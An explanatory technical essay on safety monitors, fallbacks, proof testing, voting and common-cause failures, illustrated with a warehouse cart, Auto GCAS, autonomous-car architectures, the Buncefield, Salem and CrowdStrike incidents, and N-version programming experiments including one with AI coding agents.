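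If the cart starts in a recoverable state and the monitor allows only commands that lead to another recoverable state, the fallback can always take over in time. The monitor therefore does not have to predict what the controller will do later.

An engineer can work out the recoverable states in advance, which leaves the monitor little to compute but becomes impractical for complex machines. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback while the machine runs. This handles changing surroundings better, but predictions get less accurate further into the future, and a simulation that checks only certain instants could miss a violation between them.

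Both methods rely on a model of the machine. If a wet floor halves the cart's braking, the cart needs 0.4 + 4 = 4.4 metres to stop, and a monitor that still assumes 2.4 metres will hand over much too late.

After a handover, some monitors keep the fallback in control until the machine meets a stated condition, while others return control as soon as the machine is back in a safe region. A newer kind adjusts the controller's command by the smallest amount that keeps the machine safe. It could slow the cart gradually as the person got closer, which would be less likely to tip a tall load than one hard stop.

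### Auto GCAS

Auto GCAS, the system that keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, is a monitor with a fallback, and the controller it monitors is the pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes how it saved an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, called on him three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

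The aircraft had been losing more than 900 feet a second on average, so a three-second delay would have used up nearly all of its remaining height. But a system that took over much earlier would keep getting in the way of fighter pilots, who sometimes dive and fly low on purpose. The designers therefore have to set the takeover close to the last moment when recovery still works.

The recovery leaves the aircraft temporarily safe, with its wings level and climbing, which gives the pilot time to wake up. The aircraft stays safe only while the fuel lasts and no mountain is in the way.

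The manoeuvre also depends on an accurate roll angle. If a failed navigation unit gave a false one, the same two steps that saved the student could kill a pilot who had been in no danger. The designers of Auto GCAS had to rule this out, and the tutorial lists integrity monitoring among the properties of such systems.

An integrity check compares the monitor's own data before the monitor acts on them, for example by checking that two independent sensors agree on the roll angle. If they disagree, the monitor should withhold the manoeuvre and warn the pilot, which makes it fail-open. The fighter's pilot is usually awake and flying well, so losing the monitor is less dangerous than a wrong manoeuvre, which can cause a crash by itself. The cart's designer would make its monitor fail-safe instead, since the cart can stop when its scanner fails.

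### Four designs for a motorway car

*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs for a car that drives itself on a motorway with nobody supervising it. One is triple redundancy, in which three complete controllers run in parallel and two simple voters follow the majority. The other three pair a main controller with a monitor and a fallback.

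In the channel-wise doer/checker/fallback design, one monitor checks both the main controller and the fallback, while in the layer-wise design each has its own monitor. AD-EYE's supervisor sets the conditions under which the main controller may drive, but nothing checks the fallback's output. If a design has no trustworthy commands left, the car carries out a stopping manoeuvre it prepared beforehand, such as a controlled deceleration.

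The comparison uses a mathematical model in which parts fail at random and the car ends up working, safely stopped or in an unsafe state. Complex parts, such as controllers and monitors, fail once in 100,000 hours on average, and simple ones, such as voters, once in a million hours. In the baseline case, 12.5 per cent of the complex parts' failure rate comes from common causes that disable several at once. A complex part that fails gives wrong output 30 per cent of the time and otherwise goes silent. The stored stop succeeds 85 per cent of the time. The three controllers in the redundant design run different software, so they can disagree even when none is faulty. Drago and colleagues tried rates for these disagreements from once in 10,000 hours to once in a million hours.

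The table ranks the designs over 35,000 hours of driving and in the very long run, when every car in the model has stopped permanently.

| Design | Safety over 35,000 hours | Average time in operation | Chance of ending safely in the very long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise | Highest | Medium | Low |
| Channel-wise | Second | Short | Second highest |
| AD-EYE | Lower | Short | Highest |
| Triple redundancy, rare disagreement | Near channel-wise at first, then lower | Among the longest | Low |
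| Triple redundancy, frequent disagreement | Lowest | Shortest | Higher than with rare disagreement |

The layer-wise design ranks first for safety over 35,000 hours but near the bottom in the very long run. It can keep driving after some failures, but further failures then accumulate until one is dangerous. The channel-wise design makes an emergency stop after any single failure. With three complex parts, that happens after roughly 33,000 hours on average, or nearly four years of continuous driving. The long-run ranking matters less for real cars, because the model does not include repairs and an owner would normally fix the first fault.

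Triple redundancy with frequent disagreement shows the danger of stopping a car too readily when the stop itself is unreliable. If every disagreement leaves the voters without a majority, about 39 per cent of cars will have made a stored stop within 5,000 hours. If 15 per cent of those stops went wrong, about 6 per cent of all cars would end up in an unsafe state even though none of their controllers had failed.

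Drago and colleagues also varied the chance that the stored stop succeeds, from 75 to 95 per cent. This mattered most for AD-EYE and the channel-wise design, which rely most on the stored stop. The safety of a car that stops at the first sign of trouble therefore depends in large part on how likely the stop is to succeed.

These results compare designs under shared assumptions and do not predict accident rates. The model assumes constant failure rates and leaves out delays in detecting a fault. Its parameter values are preliminary estimates that partly follow an industry group's guidelines, and nobody has checked it against real cars. The model also gives the fallback the same failure rate as the main controller, which removes one benefit of a simple fallback.

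### When the fallback fails

A fallback adds another part that can fail. It may be broken when it is needed, or it may issue dangerous commands. It can also cause false stops. In the channel-wise design, for example, the main controller stops the car when a fallback failure is detected.

The baseline figures from Drago and colleagues give a rough idea of whether it is still worth having. With no fallback, every veto leads to the stored stop, and 15 per cent of those go wrong. Now add a fallback that always succeeds when it works, and suppose that it is broken on one in 200 of the occasions when the car needs it. The car comes to harm if the broken fallback gives wrong output that nothing catches, or if it is silent and the stored stop then fails:

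0.005 × 0.3 + 0.005 × 0.7 × 0.15 ≈ 0.002

That is 0.2 per cent instead of 15 per cent. On these assumptions, the car is better off with the fallback unless the fallback is broken more than a third of the time. One assumption is that whatever disabled the main controller has not also disabled the fallback.

The weaker assumption is that a working fallback always succeeds. If it chose a harmful manoeuvre on one occasion in ten, the total would rise to about 10 per cent, eliminating most of the benefit. At Cruise, the pull-over manoeuvre ran as its programmers intended, but in a situation where it should not have run. Engineers therefore gain more from checking when a fallback is appropriate than from making its hardware slightly more reliable.

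As a precaution, a monitor can check the fallback too, as it does in both doer/checker/fallback designs. In AD-EYE, by contrast, a fallback that starts giving wrong output may go unnoticed while the car drives on. Drago and colleagues found that a larger share of such failures lengthened AD-EYE's average time in operation, because the car did not stop for undetected faults. A long running time is therefore poor evidence that a fallback works.

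But another monitor can also fail, and the designer cannot keep adding parts forever. Fu and colleagues end the chain with an emergency channel that uses no sensors and only stops the car. Their car also has a main channel and a safety channel with fewer sensors and simpler algorithms. They proved that a model of the logic for switching between channels meets five safety requirements. The emergency channel has little that can fail, but it cannot detect whether the car is in a live lane or has a person underneath.

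## Hidden failures, tests and voting

A fallback is useless if the monitor that should trigger it has stopped working, and this can go unnoticed for months. The cart's controller normally slows for people by itself and does something dangerous only about once in 10,000 hours, or a little over a year of continuous running. Until then, nobody can tell a dead monitor from a working one by watching the cart.

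The permission design turns most breakdowns into a halt, which everyone notices, but welded relay contacts or an output stuck at "permit" can leave the cart running unprotected. Engineers call this a hidden failure, or, in the standards, a dangerous undetected failure. If the cart's monitor breaks down once in 10,000 hours, as assumed earlier, and one breakdown in fifty is hidden, the rate of hidden failures, λ, is 0.000002 per hour, or about one in 57 years.

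### The chance that the monitor is dead

Suppose a technician tests the monitor every T hours, by pushing a dummy in front of the scanner and checking that the motor loses power, and repairs anything that is broken. Engineers call this a proof test. Just after it, the monitor works. If hidden failures arrive at a constant rate, the probability that the monitor is dead t hours later is

1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

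as long as λt is small. This probability climbs in an almost straight line from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so its average is half the final value:

average probability of failure on demand = (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT / 2

With a yearly test, T is 8,760 hours and the average is 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2, or 0.0088. With a monthly test, T is 730 hours and the average is 0.00073. The straight-line approximation is close here, as the exact yearly figure is 0.0087.

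An average of 0.0088 corresponds to 77 unprotected hours a year. In most years, though, the monitor never fails, and in a rare year it is out of action for about six months. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, use the same failure rate and calculate that about 56 yearly tests will pass before a hidden failure occurs. A site with 25 such components can expect to find one hidden failure about every second year. The owner of a single cart therefore cannot realistically check λ against experience and must take it from the manufacturer or an industry database.

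IEC 61508 uses this average to sort rarely needed safety functions into four safety integrity levels. Level 1 requires a value below 0.1, level 2 below 0.01, level 3 below 0.001 and level 4 below 0.0001. By this measure, the cart's monitor reaches level 2 with a yearly test and level 3 with a monthly one.

The number alone is not enough to reach the level, because the standard also has requirements for how engineers design and check the equipment. The average also has to cover the scanner, the processor and the relay together, which for reliable parts means adding their separate averages. The number is not very precise either. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2023), a guide from a British industry group, warns that failure rates often vary by a factor of three in either direction, depending on where the equipment is installed. The monthly figure could therefore be anywhere from 0.00024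 to 0.0022, the top of which only meets level 2.

### Tests that do harm

According to the formula, testing twice as often halves the risk, but tests add risks that the formula leaves out. In *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*, a memorandum within America's nuclear regulator, the NRC, Houston (1983) thought a plan to test one shutdown device every seven days might do more harm than good. Staff might forget to return the system to normal afterwards, and during each test a single fault in the remaining logic could prevent an automatic shutdown.

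Suppose each test disables the cart's monitor for one hour while the cart keeps running. The average becomes λT/2 + 1/T, which is lowest when T is √(2/λ), or 1,000 hours. Each term is then 0.001, for a total of 0.002. Weekly tests would raise the total to about 0.006. If the cart stands still during the test, the 1/T term disappears.

A technician who forgets to re-enable the monitor after a test is harder to deal with, because testing more often doesn't reduce the risk. If one test in a hundred leaves the monitor disabled until the next test, that adds 0.01 to the average probability that it is unavailable. This is more than the whole risk from hidden failures with a yearly test.

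### Buncefield

Something similar happened at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. *Buncefield* (2011), the official account by the Competent Authority (Britain's safety and environment regulators), traces the explosion there on 11 December 2005 to two failures on one tank.

Petrol had been flowing from a pipeline into Tank 912 since the previous evening. A gauge measured the level and displayed it in the control room. At 3.05 in the morning the gauge stuck, and the reading stayed flat while the tank went on filling. Three alarms, set at successively higher levels, used the same gauge, so none of them could sound. The supervisors relied on those alarms to know when to act.

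An independent high-level switch should then have closed the pipeline valves and sounded a separate alarm, but it did neither. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 5.37 and formed a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across. When someone pressed the fire alarm at 6.01, a pump started, and a spark from it probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days.

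The switch had a test lever. Raising the lever set off the alarm circuit, as the tank's floating lid would have done on reaching the switch. With the lever horizontal, the switch worked normally. Lowering the lever disabled the switch, because the manufacturer had designed the same model to detect low levels as well, and in that role the lever had to go down for a test. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the contractor's staff apparently thought it was only there to prevent tampering and installed the switch without it. After the periodic tests, they left the lever either down or free to drop.

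The switch could therefore pass a test and be out of action minutes later. An engineer who put its failure rate into λT/2 would have got a reassuringly low number. More frequent tests would have given the technicians more chances to leave the lever down. After the accident the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, nobody could check the tank's original switch at all.

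The gauge, by contrast, had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and at other times called the contractor, but nobody established the cause. The operations manager did not know how often it stuck because staff had not entered these faults in the defect log. Each time the gauge stuck during filling, the only automatic protection left was the switch, which the Competent Authority found was often inoperable too.

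### Several monitors that vote

Instead of testing more often, a designer can fit several monitors and let them vote. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, the cart stops when at least two of its three monitors signal a stop. The usual alternatives are one-out-of-two, in which either monitor can stop the cart, and two-out-of-two, in which both must signal a stop.

With one-out-of-two voting, the cart is unprotected only if both monitors are dead. If the technician tests both on the same day and they fail independently, the probability that both are dead t hours later is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 between tests. Squaring the single monitor's average would give (λT)²/4, which is too low because both monitors' probabilities of being dead rise together and peak just before the next test.

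With two-out-of-two voting, one dead monitor is enough to prevent a stop, so the risk doubles to λT. With two-out-of-three, it takes two dead monitors, and each of the three possible pairs contributes (λT)²/3, for a total of (λT)².

False stops follow the opposite pattern. Let s be the rate at which a single monitor fails in a way that signals a stop, and R the repair time. With one-out-of-two, either monitor can halt the cart, so the false-stop rate is 2s. With two-out-of-two, one monitor signals a stop at the rate 2s, but the cart halts only if the other also fails this way before the first is repaired. The probability of that is about sR, so the false-stop rate is 2s²R. With two-out-of-three, the first signal comes at the rate 3s and either of the other two monitors can supply the second, so the rate is 6s²R.

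These results follow from the 61508 Association's general formula for failure rates. They assume that someone learns at once when a single monitor calls for a stop, and that repairs are quick compared with the time between failures. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* states the first assumption for similar formulas and suggests an alarm that sounds whenever the monitors disagree.

For the cart, R is 100 hours and s is about 0.0001 per hour, since nearly all of the monitor's breakdowns halt the cart. The table shows the results for yearly tests.

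| Arrangement | Average chance of missing a danger | Value | Rate of false stops | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | λT / 2 | 0.0088 | s | Once in 10,000 hours |
| One-out-of-two | (λT)² / 3 | 0.00010 | 2s | Once in 5,000 hours |
| Two-out-of-two | λT | 0.018 | 2s²R | Once in 500,000 hours |
| Two-out-of-three | (λT)² | 0.00031 | 6s²R | Once in 170,000 hours |

Compared with a single monitor, each arrangement of two monitors reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while two-out-of-three reduces both. Two-out-of-three misses about three times as many dangers as one-out-of-two, but it makes a false stop about once in 19 years of continuous running, while one-out-of-two makes almost two a year.

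In the earlier cart example, a missed danger does 1,000 units of harm, and the controller does something dangerous 0.0001 times per hour. With those figures, two-out-of-three has the lowest total risk whenever a false stop does between about 0.1 and 430 units of harm. One-out-of-two is better when a false stop does less harm than that, and two-out-of-two is better once a false stop is nearly half as bad as hitting someone. Most machines fall within the middle range, which is why two-out-of-three is so common.

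Voting requires a third monitor and a vote counter. The counter is a single part, so voting does not protect against its failure. If its hidden failure rate is 0.0000001 per hour, a twentieth of a monitor's, it adds 0.00044 with yearly tests, more than the three monitors contribute together.

### Failures that strike together

The voting formulas assume that each monitor dies for its own reasons. But two scanners on the same cart collect the same dust, and the same technician may wire both incorrectly. Engineers allow for such common-cause failures with the beta factor, β, the fraction of a monitor's hidden failures that strike all the monitors at once. For one-out-of-two, the average becomes

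((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2

The second term treats shared failures as those of a single monitor, because the spare gives no protection against them. With yearly tests and a β of 5 per cent, this term is 0.05 × 0.0088, or 0.00044. The independent term is about 0.0001, so more than four-fifths of the risk comes from the 5 per cent of failures that are shared. The second monitor reduces the risk by a factor of about 16, whereas the formula without β gives 86. A third or fourth monitor cannot bring the total below 0.00044.

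Testing monthly instead of yearly reduces the independent term by a factor of 144, but the shared term by only 12. If each monitor is still tested yearly but the two tests are six months apart, the independent term falls by three-eighths. The 61508 Association points out that a technician who finds a fault in one monitor should then test the others for the same fault. With two monitors, this halves the shared term.

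The simple version of β gives one-out-of-two and two-out-of-three the same shared term. *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, describes a Norwegian approach that doubles this term for two-out-of-three. This is reasonable because a cause that disables just two of the three monitors is enough to defeat the vote. Using the Norwegian approach instead of the simple version raises the total for the cart from about 0.0007 to 0.0012, which moves it from level 3 to level 2.

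### Salem

In February 1983, a shared cause defeated a one-out-of-two arrangement twice in four days at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. Two circuit breakers sat one after the other in the power supply that held up the reactor's control rods. If either opened, the rods would drop and shut the reactor down.

NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012* describes two occasions when both breakers failed to open. On 22 February, while the reactor was starting up at 20 per cent power, the water in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system signalled both breakers to open, but neither did. The operators tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later. Investigators concentrated on why the operators had tripped the reactor and missed that the breakers had failed, so the plant started up again. On 25 February, at 12 per cent power, both breakers failed again, and the operators took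 25 seconds to trip the reactor.

The event of 22 February was in effect a test of the breakers. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*, control-room indications and computer data showed that the breakers had failed. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine until then.

Like the cart's relay, the automatic trip relied on a loss of current, which was supposed to let a spring open the breaker. Wyman and Johnson (1997) explain in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* that the pivots had not been given the lubrication they needed, and the spring was too weak to overcome the friction. Both breakers used this mechanism and had been neglected in the same way. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failure to excessive wear from improper maintenance.

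The manual trip succeeded because it also sent current through a second coil, the shunt trip, which opened the breaker by a simpler mechanism. The shunt trip was not fail-safe, because it needed power to work. The spring mechanism tripped when its coil lost power, which protected against a lost supply, but a stuck latch could still keep the breaker closed. Houston noted that the spring mechanism accounted for over 70 per cent of known breaker failures, and that constant heating of its coil might be one reason.

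Houston also calculated how often Salem should test its breakers to keep the average chance of failure at 0.00003. He first treated the pair as a single system that had failed once in 250 reactor-years, and the formula λT/2 gave a test every 6 days. He then assumed that the two breakers failed independently. Reactors of this make had reported 21 failures of individual breakers in 220 reactor-years, and the one-out-of-two formula gave a test every 35 days. Accounting for the joint failure that had just occurred therefore requires nearly six times as many tests to meet the same target. Houston called both calculations preliminary, and a single joint failure is weak evidence for any rate.

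*Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* records that plants had already reported cases in which one breaker of a pair failed to open. Wyman and Johnson observe that a shared weakness often looks like a series of unrelated failures, because differences in wear and surroundings spread the failures over time. An engineer who sees one of two identical monitors fail should therefore ask whether the other is about to fail in the same way.

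Afterwards the NRC required reactors of this type to send the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well. It also required separate tests of the two trip mechanisms, because a test that triggers both at once will pass even if one of them has failed.

### Who monitors the monitor

A second unit, such as a watchdog timer, can detect a monitor failure that would otherwise go unnoticed. That unit can fail too, and so can anything added to check it. Designers end this chain of checks with a scheduled test by a person, a self-test that catches a known share of faults, or a part whose physical failures are harmless.

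The chain of checkers can be short because each added checker has less risk left to remove. Suppose the cart's monitor runs a self-test every minute that detects 90 per cent of its otherwise hidden failures and stops the cart when it finds one. With a yearly proof test, the self-test reduces the average chance that the monitor is dead from 0.0088 to 0.00088. If the self-test is itself out of order 1 per cent of the time, that adds roughly 0.0088 × 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.00008. A perfect checker for the self-test would remove only that 0.00008, so the designer would do better to widen the self-test to cover more of the faults behind the remaining 0.00088.

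A self-test can also interfere with the function it checks. Wyman and Johnson describe controllers at the Turkey Point nuclear plant that were supposed to abandon their self-tests as soon as the plant needed its emergency diesel generators. A software bug prevented this, but engineers found it during a test, before it could do any harm.

The claim that a part fails harmlessly needs evidence too. A type of relay widely used in reactor protection systems was supposed to change position when its current stopped. Wyman and Johnson report that it sometimes failed to do so because coil parts had cracked or melted, or because insulation had vaporised and settled on the contacts. They also describe shutdown systems whose designers assumed the air supply would fail by bleeding away completely. The designers had not dealt properly with a partial loss of air, which could let water collect where it would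 obstruct the control rods.

A scheduled test has a coverage as well, and it is rarely complete. Suppose the cart's yearly test misses 10 per cent of the hidden failures, perhaps because the technician always uses the same dummy in the same place. Those failures last until the owner replaces the monitor. The 61508 Association treats them with the same formula, but puts the replacement interval in place of T. If the owner replaces the monitor after 20 years, or 175,200 hours, the average is

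0.0000018 × 8,760 / 2 + 0.0000002 × 175,200 / 2 ≈ 0.025

This is almost three times the original 0.0088, and the monitor drops from level 2 to level 1. Monthly tests would reduce the figure only to about 0.018. When a test misses some failures, repeating it more often helps little, so the owner should improve the test or replace the monitor sooner.

### What tests cannot show

A test checks whether the monitor does what its designers expected, so it cannot reveal that they expected the wrong thing. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a fire detector in the wrong place, which passes every test and still fails to respond to a fire. Testing it more often does not help. The Norwegian method therefore adds a separate probability, independent of T, for failures that no test reveals.

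Voting does not help either, because all the monitors follow the same specification. Wyman and Johnson cite evidence that mistakes in requirements cause much more trouble than mistakes in code, and that separate teams programming from one faulty specification will all reproduce its error. Littlewood and Rushby think worn and broken parts pose a small risk compared with design faults. If they are right, λT/2 covers the smaller part of a monitor's chance of failing.

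In the earlier cart example, one dangerous failure in twenty involved someone leaning out above the flat plane that the scanner sweeps. The scanner therefore has a 0.05 chance of missing a danger because of this blind spot, almost six times the 0.0088 chance from hidden failures. Testing with a dummy standing on the floor will never reveal the blind spot. Testing with a dummy leaning out from a packing table would reveal it, but a designer who had thought of that test would probably have fitted the second scanner already.

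## How separate the monitor should be

A second scanner of the same kind would have the same blind spot as the first. An extra unit helps only if it works when the other fails, whether the pair is two monitors or a controller and its monitor. Two failures are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. The probability that both happen is then the product of their separate probabilities. If two independent units each fail once in a thousand times, both fail together once in a million. If whatever defeats one always defeats the other, both fail together once in a thousand times, as often as a single unit would.

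A designer can make the two units more independent only by removing the things they share. The table lists the main ones for the cart.

| Shared part | How one fault can defeat both units | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Dust on the only scanner hides a person from controller and monitor alike | Give the monitor a sensor of a different kind |
| Power | A dip in voltage freezes both computers while the motor keeps turning | Give the monitor its own supply |
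| Processor | The operating system hangs and stops both programs | Run the monitor on its own chip |
| Specification | The only specification covers people standing on the floor, so neither program looks higher | Derive the monitor's rule from the hazard itself |
| Developers | One engineer uses the wrong formula for stopping distance in both programs | Use another team, or give the monitor a different task |
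| Training data | Two neural networks learned from pictures in which nobody crouches | Have the monitor measure distances instead of recognising people |

In the cart calculation, shared parts (the term M1) accounted for half of the remaining missed dangers. A developer can buy a second sensor, battery or processor to avoid sharing those parts. Separating what two teams know and assume is harder, because nobody can list the assumptions they share.

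Wyman and Johnson explain how American nuclear engineers search for shared weaknesses. They divide a protection system into blocks, choose one, and assume every identical block fails at the same moment. Then they go through the accidents in the plant's safety analysis and check whether the remaining equipment could cope with each. If it could not, the regulator requires a different means of protection, with a documented reason to believe the same cause will not disable it. On a cart whose controller and monitor use the same model of laser scanner, an engineer using this method would assume both scanners fail. That leaves nothing on the cart to detect a person, so it needs something like a bumper that cuts the drive on contact.

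Wyman and Johnson consider two kinds of difference particularly strong: functional diversity, where the second system does a different job, and signal diversity, where it measures a different quantity. They concede that deciding what counts as different takes judgement, and that a poor analysis is much more often too optimistic than too strict.

A cancelled Space Shuttle launch shows how easily a shared part can go unnoticed. Four identical computers controlled the Shuttle, and a fifth, with different hardware and software, served as a backup. All five took their timing from one clock. A few minutes before the launch, a clock synchronisation problem made the four main computers appear to fail, and the controllers called the launch off.

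### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers once hoped to get independence by having separate people write separate programs. In N-version programming, several teams work from one specification without talking to each other, and the machine follows the majority of their programs. Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of this idea, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, in 1986.

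Students at two American universities, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California, each wrote a program for an imaginary anti-missile system that read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have filtered out mistakes that the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million tests and compared each program's 241 results per test with those of a program they trusted.

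Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 of the million tests. One of the California programs failed on 936, including all 323. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would be expected to fail together on about 0.3 tests (323 × 936 / 1,000,000). An engineer who used the California program to check the Virginia one would not have had the right answer for any of the tests the Virginia program failed.

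The programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when the computer rounds. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis rather than the specification. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the shared mistakes.

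The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other programs. They claim only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the multiplication predicts, not that it is useless. A later analysis by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggests that minor differences in how the teams work would do little to reduce the overlap. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for machines that must almost never fail, because joint failures would be so rare that nobody could test for long enough to count them.

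AI has made it cheap to write several versions of a program, so researchers have repeated the experiment. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to five coding agents running 23 language models, and had each combination write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those then made no mistakes in a million tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The other 21 programs form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both programs failed on exactly the same tests. Many of these 121 pairs were written by different agents or in different languages.

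The most common mistake was again geometrical. Some conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long flat triangle is far larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Ron and colleagues name overlapping training data as one possible reason why programs share such mistakes, but their experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the shared specification.

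Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times in a million on average, while a trio that followed the majority failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made, but not those that several shared.

An engineer who has one language model check another should therefore not assume that models from different suppliers will make different mistakes, although judging an agent's actions is a different task from writing geometry programs. It is safer to give the monitor a different problem from the one the system it checks is solving. All the programs in these experiments computed the same 241 results, whereas the cart's monitor only compares a distance with a limit, so it can't make route-planning mistakes.

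### A monitor inside the operating system

Separation also has a drawback, because a monitor further from the controller can observe less and block less. Falcon, a program sold by the security company CrowdStrike, is a monitor with a veto because it watches computers for malicious software and can stop it. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Windows closes an ordinary program that tries to read memory it has no right to, but if a kernel driver does this, the whole computer crashes.

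CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why the company accepts that risk. From the kernel, Falcon can see new processes and file changes across the whole system, and can block malware as it runs or is written to disk. It also starts early enough to catch malware that launches before ordinary programs do.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers new detection rules for Falcon, its security software. One rule needed 21 pieces of data, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the twenty-first, it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. More than eight million computers went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

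The mismatch had been there since February. Until July, every rule and every test had used a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the twenty-first place, so Falcon had never read that input. CrowdStrike's program for checking new rules before release approved the faulty rule because it relied on the same definition as the rule, which listed 21 inputs. Falcon itself was also not fully separate from the machines it guarded, because it shared their kernel.

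Because Falcon ran in the kernel, the error caused a false stop on every affected machine at nearly the same time. If Falcon had run as an ordinary program, the same error would probably have closed only Falcon and left the computers working without protection. For most owners, that would have been much less harmful, as long as no attacker exploited the gap.

CrowdStrike has since made Falcon check the length of the list before reading from it. The company also releases new rules to a few machines first and lets customers choose when to receive them. A staged release is a form of separation in time, since a bad rule can reach only the first group before somebody notices. CrowdStrike is moving functions out of the kernel as Windows allows, but thinks much work remains before a strong security product could do without a kernel driver.

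### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive

Falcon receives data that a program can read directly. A car's monitor has to interpret camera images or laser readings, and this step, called perception, is usually more complicated than steering. In the Simplex architecture, both controllers receive data that the same perception software has interpreted. If that software fails to detect a pedestrian, the simple controller receives no information about the pedestrian either.

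Giving the monitor its own, simpler perception is the obvious remedy, but it brings back the conflict Jackson and colleagues describe, in which a car's monitor cannot be verifiable, tolerant of safe actions and sensitive to danger all at once.

A monitor can have any two of the three properties of being verifiable, sensitive and tolerant. For example, one that never lets the car move is verifiable and sensitive, and one that never intervenes is verifiable and tolerant. Jackson and colleagues classify existing products in the same way. Automatic emergency braking is simple and rarely interferes, but it may brake too late to prevent a collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for safe distances between road users, can be both tolerant and sensitive because it uses the car's full perception software, which is too complex to verify.

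Snow makes it hard to set the monitor's threshold for braking. Suppose the monitor brakes when more than 10 per cent of the laser readings come from something close. A motorcycle may produce fewer than that, so the monitor could miss it, but with a lower threshold the car would brake for snow. The claim that no verifiable rule can tell snow from a motorcycle is based on experience rather than proof, so someone may still find a simple rule that works.

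Their way out is the arrangement in which the controller selects signed laser readings as evidence and the monitor only checks them. They call the package of evidence a certificate, and the monitor makes three checks on it:

1. Every reading lies beyond the car's stopping distance.
2. The readings reach from one edge of the lane to the other, and from bottom to top.
3. No gap between neighbouring readings is larger than a set size.

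Each reading proves that the laser beam had a clear path from the scanner to the point where it was reflected. If the readings cover the lane densely enough, no obstacle wider and taller than the largest permitted gap can be within the stopping distance. The controller may leave out readings that it classifies as snow, because the beams that pass between the flakes still cover the lane. If it wrongly leaves out the readings from a fallen branch, it leaves a gap in the coverage, and the monitor refuses the certificate.

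Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches, and both cases came out as intended. The monitor had 32 lines of code, which they proved correct by hand, while the controller's side had 2,162. All but 98 of the controller side's lines belong to general-purpose libraries, so the difference is less striking than it looks, although a monitor that filtered out snow itself would probably need such libraries too.

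This monitor is less separate than a conventional one. It shares the laser scanner with the controller, so a faulty scanner still counts towards M1, and it depends on the controller for its evidence. That dependence is acceptable because a faulty controller can cause a false stop by failing to supply a good certificate, but it cannot forge one and cause a missed danger. Jackson and colleagues admit that the dependence becomes a problem where stopping is itself risky.

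The certificate also doesn't identify what an obstacle is, so a paper bag counts as blocking the road just as a rock of the same size does. A tall, thin pole can fit into a permitted gap. The method needs a controller that can provide evidence for its decisions, which a single neural network that turns camera images straight into steering commands may be unable to do.

### When the controller learns

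Even a monitor with its own sensor, processor and program depends on the controller in one respect, because the controller decides which dangers reach it. Engineers call the share of those dangers that the monitor averts its coverage. The rate of accidents is then

accidents with the monitor = accidents without it × (1 − coverage)

The monitor's coverage can fall as the controller improves, so a figure measured once may not stay accurate. Suppose the cart's controller does something dangerous 100 times in a million hours, and the scanner can detect the person in 80 of those cases. The coverage is 0.8, and the monitor misses 20 cases. Further training then removes 70 of the 80 detectable cases but adds 5 in which someone leans out above the scanner's plane. The controller now does something dangerous 35 times, but the monitor stops only 10 of those, so coverage has fallen to about 0.29. The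 monitor misses the other 25, and the cart is less safe than before.

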